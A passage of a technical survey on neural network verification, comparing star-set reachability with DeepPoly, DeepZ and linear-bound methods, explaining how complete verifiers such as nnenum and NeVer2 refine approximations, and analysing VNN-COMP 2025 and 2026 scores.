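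But they wrote abs-dom themselves inside NNV, and it does not behave like the original DeepPoly. On the medium network, abs-dom took ten times as long at δ = 0.015 as at δ = 0.005, whereas DeepPoly does about the same amount of computation for a small input set as for a large one. The memory errors also appeared only at larger values of δ. Both patterns suggest that abs-dom accumulated variables for unstable neurons, while DeepPoly stores two linear bounds per neuron. Looser ranges would also make abs-dom treat more neurons as unstable, which may be why it was slower than the star on the two larger networks.

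The software differs too. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), the original DeepPoly and DeepZ do their linear algebra in ELINA, a dedicated C library, while NNV runs in MATLAB. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports that a GPU version of DeepPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image. On the medium network at δ = 0.015, abs-dom took about 31 seconds per image. The networks and hardware were different, so these times don't measure a speed-up, but they give little reason to think that the star is faster than DeepPoly.

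The star method's running times also depend heavily on the program. On the medium network with d = 240 and δ = 0.015, it took about 25 seconds per image in 2020. When Tran and colleagues repeated the test on another computer for the StarV paper, NNV took 5.4 seconds and StarV's ImageStars took 0.9 seconds. Each of the three runs proved 88 cases.

The number of proofs is therefore better evidence than the running time. Even so, the original DeepPoly might produce more than the 38 proofs abs-dom did, because abs-dom may choose different lower lines or use looser intermediate bounds.

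### A test against the original DeepZ

The appendix of the ImageStar paper compares the star with ERAN's original implementation of DeepZ. Tran and colleagues used ERAN's network for CIFAR-10 photographs, which has four convolutional layers and two max-pooling layers. The network classified 48 of the 100 test images correctly, so they tested only those.

In this test, the attack can brighten any pixel within δ of full brightness to any value up to 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger δ therefore affects more pixels and allows wider ranges.

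| δ | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by star | DeepZ time | Star time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 48 | 48 | 115 s | 78 s |
| 0.008 | 46 | 47 | 122 s | 155 s |
| 0.010 | 46 | 47 | 123 s | 154 s |
| 0.012 | 44 | 46 | 130 s | 454 s |
| 0.015 | 44 | 46 | 129 s | 468 s |

The star's advantage here is only one or two images. It was faster than DeepZ at the smallest δ but 3.6 times slower at the largest, because its time grew sixfold while DeepZ's grew by 12%. This difference in growth is expected, since the star method solves LPs and DeepZ does not.

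The original DeepZ also performed much better than NNV's version of the zonotope method did on MNIST. It took less than three seconds per image and proved at least 44 of the 48 cases at every δ, whereas NNV's version proved none and took 93 seconds on one digit. The networks and attacks differed, so the implementation may not explain the whole gap, but the MNIST results are clearly a poor guide to how DeepZ itself performs on images.

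### VGG16 and VGG19

VGG16 and VGG19 classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. VGG16 alone has 138 million parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues. Tran and colleagues tested both networks on 20 photographs of bell peppers. For each photograph, they used an attack called DeepFool to find a similar image that the network misclassifies. The input set was a short piece of the straight line between the two images:

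original + (l + δ)(misclassified − original), where 0 ≤ δ ≤ δₘₐₓ

In the main test, l was 0.96, 0.97 or 0.98, so the set lay close to the misclassified image. The value of δₘₐₓ was 10⁻⁷ or 2 × 10⁻⁷.

All the pixels that change in this set change together, so the input star has only one predicate variable. The segment covers at most one five-millionth of the distance between the two images. If DeepFool changes a pixel by 10 brightness levels, that pixel can vary by at most 0.000002 of a level within the set. Near a value of 200, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.000015 apart, so a computer using them would usually round all of that pixel's possible values to the same number.

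On sets this small, the star and abs-dom proved the same percentage of cases, 85% for VGG16 and 95% or 100% for VGG19. Their times were similar in most settings, at just over 300 seconds. The largest difference was on VGG19 with l = 0.96 and the larger δₘₐₓ, where abs-dom took 885 seconds and the star took 339.

Even exact analysis was practical. On one photograph, the exact method took 64 to 68 seconds for VGG16, and the approximate star took 59 to 61. As in the background section's single-input example, the neurons' bends only cut the segment into successive pieces, so the number of stars grows slowly. Times varied more for VGG19, from 67 seconds to half an hour with the exact method and from 63 to 201 seconds with the approximate star.

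The exact method also showed that VGG19 was not robust at l = 98%, where the approximate star could only return "unknown". With the smaller δₘₐₓ, the exact answer took just three seconds longer. One of the counterexamples was an image of a pepper that VGG19 labels as a strawberry.

These tests show that an ImageStar can pass through a very large network, but a useful robustness guarantee requires a much larger input set. The VGG16 benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe includes problems in which a single pixel can vary and others in which all 150,528 input values can.

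The later StarV experiments, covered in the section on costs, were more demanding because they let many pixels vary independently, though only by tiny amounts. nnenum took about 16% longer than StarV's faster sparse format when 200 pixels could vary and 24% longer with 400. It reached the 12-hour limit with 1,000 pixels and ran out of memory with 3,000. Tran and colleagues ran nnenum on a "relufied" version of the network, which presumably expresses max-pooling through ReLUs, so the two tools were not tested on exactly the same network.

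### NNV3's results in 2026

NNV3's experiments on MNIST use much larger changes. As described in the section on costs, Tumlin and colleagues compared a relaxed star with the MathWorks version of DeepPoly on a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. DeepPoly took 10.3 seconds. The star was faster for changes of two brightness levels, at 8.8 seconds, but slower for changes of four, at 13.9 seconds.

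This is a fairer test of speed than the one in 2020, because a separate company wrote the DeepPoly implementation. It cannot show which method is tighter, because neither failed on any image. A search for the largest provable change, like the one in 2019, would have shown whether the star could prove cases with changes too large for DeepPoly.

Tumlin and colleagues also applied stars to short videos and to networks with uncertain weights. On four-frame videos based on MNIST, NNV3 proved 7 of 10 cases and returned "unknown" for the other three, whether the changes were one, two or three brightness levels. The average time stayed between 35 and 38 seconds per video, so a larger input set does not always make the method noticeably slower.

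In the test of uncertain weights, each image stayed fixed while the weights of one layer varied by 0.2% of that layer's weight range, which is about the size of the rounding error from storing weights with 8 bits. NNV3 proved that the label could not change for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method, Certificated-Robust.

On two benchmarks from the verification competition, the star proved no more cases than simple interval bounds did. One contains convolutional networks that use sensor data, instead of images, to estimate how long an aircraft component will last. On its 62 cases, NNV3's approximate star and the MathWorks interval method each proved 10 safe, found 47 violations and left 5 unknown. The star was faster, at 0.29 seconds per case compared with 0.65. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's robustness problems change only 2 to 16 inputs, which should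 keep the star small.

The other benchmark, OVAL21, contains 30 cases on convolutional image classifiers.

| Method | Proved safe | Violated | Unknown | Timed out | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate star | 0 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 33.47 s |
| Intervals | 0 | 9 | 21 | 0 | 0.28 s |

The star method proved none of the cases safe within the 900-second limit for each. As in NNV3's aircraft results, the mean time must leave out the timeouts. At least 10 cases are real violations, so no method could have proved more than 20 safe. Extra time would not help with the 14 unknown cases, because the method had already finished building its star and cannot tighten it.

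## The approximate star inside complete verifiers

When the approximate star returns "unknown", a complete verifier tests whether the apparent violation is real. If it is not, the verifier divides the problem into smaller ones that it can analyse more tightly.

### Testing a candidate and splitting a neuron

The two-neuron network from earlier sections shows the whole cycle. Its pre-activations are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum of its two ReLU outputs never exceeds 2, but the approximate star gives an upper bound of 3.

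Suppose first that a sum of 1.8 or more is unsafe. The first two entries of the LP's solution, α = (1, 0, 1.5, 1.5), form an input to the network, so the verifier runs the network on (1, 0). The outputs sum to 2, which is a real violation, so the verifier can stop.

Now suppose that only a sum of 2.5 or more is unsafe. The same candidate still gives a sum of 2, which is now safe, so it is a spurious counterexample. This doesn't prove the network safe, because some other input might be unsafe. The verifier therefore has to tighten the relaxation.

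It does this by splitting an unstable neuron, which replaces the neuron's triangle with the two line segments of the ReLU's graph, one in each of two new stars. If the star had m variables and n rows before this neuron's triangle was added, the sizes are as follows.

| Treatment of neuron i | Output of the neuron | Variables | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | αₘ₊₁ | m + 1 | n + 3 |
| Piece with xᵢ ≤ 0 | 0 | m | n + 1 |
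| Piece with xᵢ ≥ 0 | cᵢ + Vᵢα | m | n + 1 |

Within each piece the output is a linear function of the old variables, so the added variable disappears along with its error.

Splitting the first neuron of the example gives two pieces:

- **z₁ ≤ 0:** The first output is 0. The second is at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1, and so at most 2. This piece is safe.
- **z₁ ≥ 0:** The first output is x₁ + x₂. The second neuron still has its triangle, so the sum is at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which reaches 3 at the input (1, 1). The network's real sum there is 2, so this candidate is spurious too.

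The verifier therefore splits the second neuron only in the second piece. Where z₂ ≥ 0, the sum is 2x₁, and where z₂ ≤ 0, it is x₁ + x₂. Neither exceeds 2, so the network is safe.

The proof ends with three stars, while the exact method would produce four. The reduction can be far larger in a deep network. If the approximate star proves a piece safe while 20 neurons are still unstable on it, the verifier avoids splitting it into as many as 2²⁰ (about a million) stars.

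The procedure is complete because each split fixes one neuron as active or inactive, and there are finitely many neurons. A piece with no triangle relaxations left is exact, so any unsafe point in it comes from a real input. But the worst-case running time is still exponential, and a verifier that ends up splitting everything has also spent time computing approximations that were too loose to prove anything.

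### How nnenum orders the work

nnenum uses this cycle with several levels of approximation. According to the tool's documentation, *nnenum*, it combines three types of zonotope with the triangle star. For each piece, it

1. passes zonotopes through the rest of the network, which needs few or no LPs
2. tries the triangle star if the zonotopes do not prove the piece safe
3. splits a neuron if the star fails as well, and repeats the process on both new pieces.

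Processor cores can work on different pieces at the same time. The tool can also run standard attacks from the Foolbox library, which may find a violation before the search does.

Several zonotopes can give better bounds than one because each can be tighter on a different quantity, as with DeepZ and plain intervals earlier. A verifier can then keep the tightest bound on each quantity.

The choice of neuron also matters. The 2021 paper on the *nnenum* tool reports that directly applying the classic cycle of approximation and refinement slows verification, because over-approximation errors cascade. It proposes a set of optimisations to address this and evaluates them systematically.

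Such errors can make a verifier do unnecessary work. Suppose the example has another neuron whose pre-activation is the sum of the two outputs minus 2.5. The pre-activation's true maximum is −0.5, so the neuron is stable, but the star gives a range of −2.5 to 0.5. If the verifier splits this neuron, the piece where the pre-activation is positive contains only points that the network never produces. The verifier might then split that piece many more times.

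nnenum avoids this by making the first over-approximated step exact, as Link (2025), in *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR*, explains. Everything before the split is then exact, so both pieces contain values the network really produces. The remaining triangles also start from a smaller set, which can tighten them or make them unnecessary.

nnenum, which uses this design, did well in the first verification competition, held in the summer of 2020. It was the only tool to solve every ACAS Xu problem, and it took less than ten seconds on each. Bak (2020), in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, counts 186 problems in that category. nnenum was also among the best tools on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems.

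Those times are much shorter than those of nnenum's exact mode, which needed 408 seconds for property 1 on network 4-6. The hardware may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 times. So although a single approximate star proved only 68 of 180 cases on these networks, over-approximation is very useful there when a verifier combines it with splitting. The competition result does not separate the triangle star's contribution from that of the zonotopes.

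Later versions of nnenum moved closer to DeepPoly. The tool has preliminary support for propagating one lower and one upper bound per neuron, in addition to zonotopes, according to the team's description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). For 2026, the team reduced the memory needed for convolutions and added some support for residual connections.

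### Letting the counterexample choose the neuron

Always splitting the first unstable neuron is simple, but that neuron may be unrelated to the failed proof. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a long-established method in software and hardware verification, instead uses the spurious counterexample to decide what to refine.

In the earlier case, an output of the two-neuron network is unsafe if its first coordinate is at least 2 and its second is at least 0.5. The star contains the unsafe point (2, 1), but the network outputs (2, 0) at the input (1, 1), so the error comes entirely from the second triangle.

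Splitting the second neuron proves safety without further splits. Where z₂ ≤ 0, the second output is 0. Where z₂ ≥ 0, a first output of 2 forces both inputs to be 1, so the second output is again 0. If the verifier splits the first neuron instead, the piece with z₁ ≥ 0 still contains (2, 1), so the verifier must also split the second neuron.

Link's Aachen thesis builds a complete verifier on this principle. The verifier begins with as many over-approximated steps as possible and looks for counterexamples in the result. If one is spurious, it finds the step that introduced it and makes that step exact. Finding and tracing counterexamples both require checking whether sets of constraints have a solution, which the verifier does with Z3, a general-purpose solver.

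The method works for ReLU and four other piecewise linear activation functions, and Link implemented it in HyPro, an open-source C++ library. The tests use drone, sonar and thermostat benchmarks. Link concludes only that the method can be faster than exact analysis alone. It is faster when the splits it avoids would have taken longer than the extra checks that tracing requires.

In *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi and Guidotti (2022) choose which neurons to split by giving every neuron a refinement level. Their tool, NeVer2, uses a triangle for a neuron at level 0 and splits on a neuron at any higher level.

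The refinement has five steps:

1. Run the approximate star with a triangle at every unstable neuron.
2. If the star meets the unsafe set, pick a random point from the intersection.
3. Search for an input whose real output is close to that point. The program samples a cloud of inputs, keeps the best one, and samples again around it.
4. If this finds a real violation, stop. Otherwise, measure how relevant each neuron is to the input found, using a technique from research on explaining neural networks.
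5. Combine the relevance scores with the areas of the triangles, choose which neurons to split, and run the analysis again.

Step 3 searches for an input whose real output is near the unsafe region. This is slower than reading the candidate input directly from the LP solution, but the LP's candidate may produce an output far from that region.

Demarchi and Guidotti tested nine safe ACAS Xu cases, on properties 3 and 4, that the approximate star could not prove. They compared three ways of choosing six neurons to split. An older "mixed" method ranks the neurons in each layer by the areas of their triangles and splits one, without using a counterexample. The first new method multiplies relevance by area and takes the six highest-scoring neurons in the whole network. The second takes one neuron per layer, using relevance to weight the older ranking. Because the new methods involve random sampling,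 Demarchi and Guidotti ran each one ten times per case.

| How the method chooses neurons | Successful proofs | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Area, one per layer (mixed) | 9 of 9 cases | 6 to 15 s |
| Relevance × area, whole network | 58 of 90 runs | 10 to 17 s |
| Area weighted by relevance, one per layer | 55 of 90 runs | 7 to 14 s |

The counterexample therefore made the choice worse. Both new methods failed in all ten runs on property 4 for networks 1-1 and 1-3. Demarchi and Guidotti think the reason is that the new methods use triangle areas from the first run, but each split changes the triangles in later layers. The mixed method measures a layer's triangles only after refining the layers before it.

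The mixed method's result is encouraging for the approximate star. Splitting on six neurons, which produces at most 2⁶ = 64 stars, was enough to prove all nine cases, including the three that the approximate star had failed to prove in 2019. On those three, the mixed method took 6 to 10 seconds on a laptop, which was still slower than the 3 or 4 seconds for nnenum's exact mode with 12 threads.

A third approach uses a hybrid zonotope to keep the splits inside one set. Some of a hybrid zonotope's variables range over an interval, and the others can only be −1 or 1. A binary variable can indicate which side of zero a pre-activation is on, so a single set can represent a ReLU exactly. A solver may still have to search through exponentially many combinations of binary values.

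Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, limit this search by capping the number of binary variables. They rank the unstable neurons in all layers together by triangle area and relax some of them to stay within the cap. If the cap is high enough, the result is exact. NeVer2's mixed method is similar but compares neurons only within each layer.

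### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, tests complete tools against each other. A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each incorrect one. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. The main track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026.

| Tool | 2025 score (place) | 2026 score (place) |
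|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 (1st) | 2,344.0 (1st) |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 (2nd) |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 (3rd) | 1,813.6 (3rd) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 (2nd) | 1,725.5 (4th) |
| NNV | 796.4 (5th) | 1,149.5 (5th) |
| CORA | 987.2 (4th) | 1,055.5 (6th) |
| nnenum | 740.3 (6th) | 489.3 (11th) |

α,β-CROWN won both years. It adds splitting to α-CROWN, the method with adjustable slopes, and runs the bound calculations on a GPU. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools are again those that combine linear bounds, splitting and GPUs.

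Unlike the verifiers above, NNV switches methods instead of refining one star. It first runs the network on sample inputs to look for a violation. It then tries a relaxed star, then a tighter approximation with a zonotope prefilter, and finally exact analysis where practical. The exact analysis therefore does not use a failed approximation to choose where to split.

The 2026 results vary greatly by benchmark. The table counts correct answers, both proofs and violations.

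| Benchmark | Problems | NNV | nnenum | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 177 | 183 | 186 |
| Aircraft component lifetime | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Sentence classification | 1,080 | 899 | 841 | 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 200 | 105 | – | 160 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 200 | 90 | – | 177 |
| Networks with destabilised neurons | 120 | 57 | – | 120 |
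| VGG16 | 18 | – | – | 18 |

Star-based tools match or nearly match the winner on the three aircraft benchmarks but fall well behind on the photograph benchmarks. The destabilised networks are especially hard for star-based tools because their designers rewrote each one to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the star larger.

### What the scores can and cannot show about stars

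The scores measure whole programs, so they don't show that stars are a worse way to represent sets than linear bounds. On the first nine ACAS Xu problems in 2026, all of them safe, nnenum took 1.0 to 3.6 seconds and NNV took 19 to 98. The winner, α,β-CROWN, took 1.5 to 2.4 seconds. Although nnenum and NNV both use stars, nnenum's times are much closer to α,β-CROWN's than to NNV's.

The organisers offer machines of equal cost, and nnenum ran on one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. NNV used its GPU only for its probabilistic method. The results therefore compare stars on CPUs with linear bounds on GPUs, and cannot show how well a star-based tool with a fast GPU solver would perform.

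A verifier's score also depends on how well it finds violations. On a benchmark of image classifiers from the CORA team, nnenum proved 21 cases safe, close to α,β-CROWN's 25, but it found only 1 violation while α,β-CROWN found 127. Its score of 14.5 mostly reflects this weak search for violations. NNV found 104 violations but proved no cases safe.

Penalties can also distort the results. In 2026 nnenum was penalized for 58 incorrect answers, 54 of them on sentence classification, where it had given none in 2025. Many were probably counterexamples that failed a stricter check introduced in 2026, rather than false proofs. nnenum fell to 11th place mainly because it scored points on only 11 of the 24 benchmarks. Without the penalties it would have scored about 617 and still placed 11th.

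NNV's score in the 2025 competition depends on the tolerance for rounding errors in counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. NNV and nnenum swapped places under the second rule, mostly because of CIFAR-100. NNV had reported 190 of that benchmark's 200 cases as safe, while α,β-CROWN reported violations in 29, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 19. Under the second rule, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong, and its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0. A sound star method should not produce false proofs, so these answers probably came from NNV's probabilistic method. In 2026, NNV had no incorrect answers.

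SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline entry written by one of the organisers, runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, with no splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 safe ACAS Xu cases, while α,β-CROWN proved all of them. A single approximate star also leaves many of these cases unproved. On these networks, a verifier gains more from splitting than from the tightest possible single relaxation.

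This helps explain why linear bounds do so well despite being looser than a star with LPs at every layer. If, for illustration, bounding a piece took a second with LPs and a millisecond with linear bounds, linear bounds could handle about 1,000 pieces in the time LPs take for one, which is roughly the number produced by splitting on ten neurons in every combination. The star is the better choice only if its tighter bounds avoid more splits than linear bounds could process in the extra time.

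Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, uses both star sets and linear bounds with adjustable slopes, along with zonotopes, integer programming and splitting on a GPU. Its developers, from the same Stony Brook group as nnenum, built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and gave no incorrect answers, but the scores do not show how many of those proofs needed a star.
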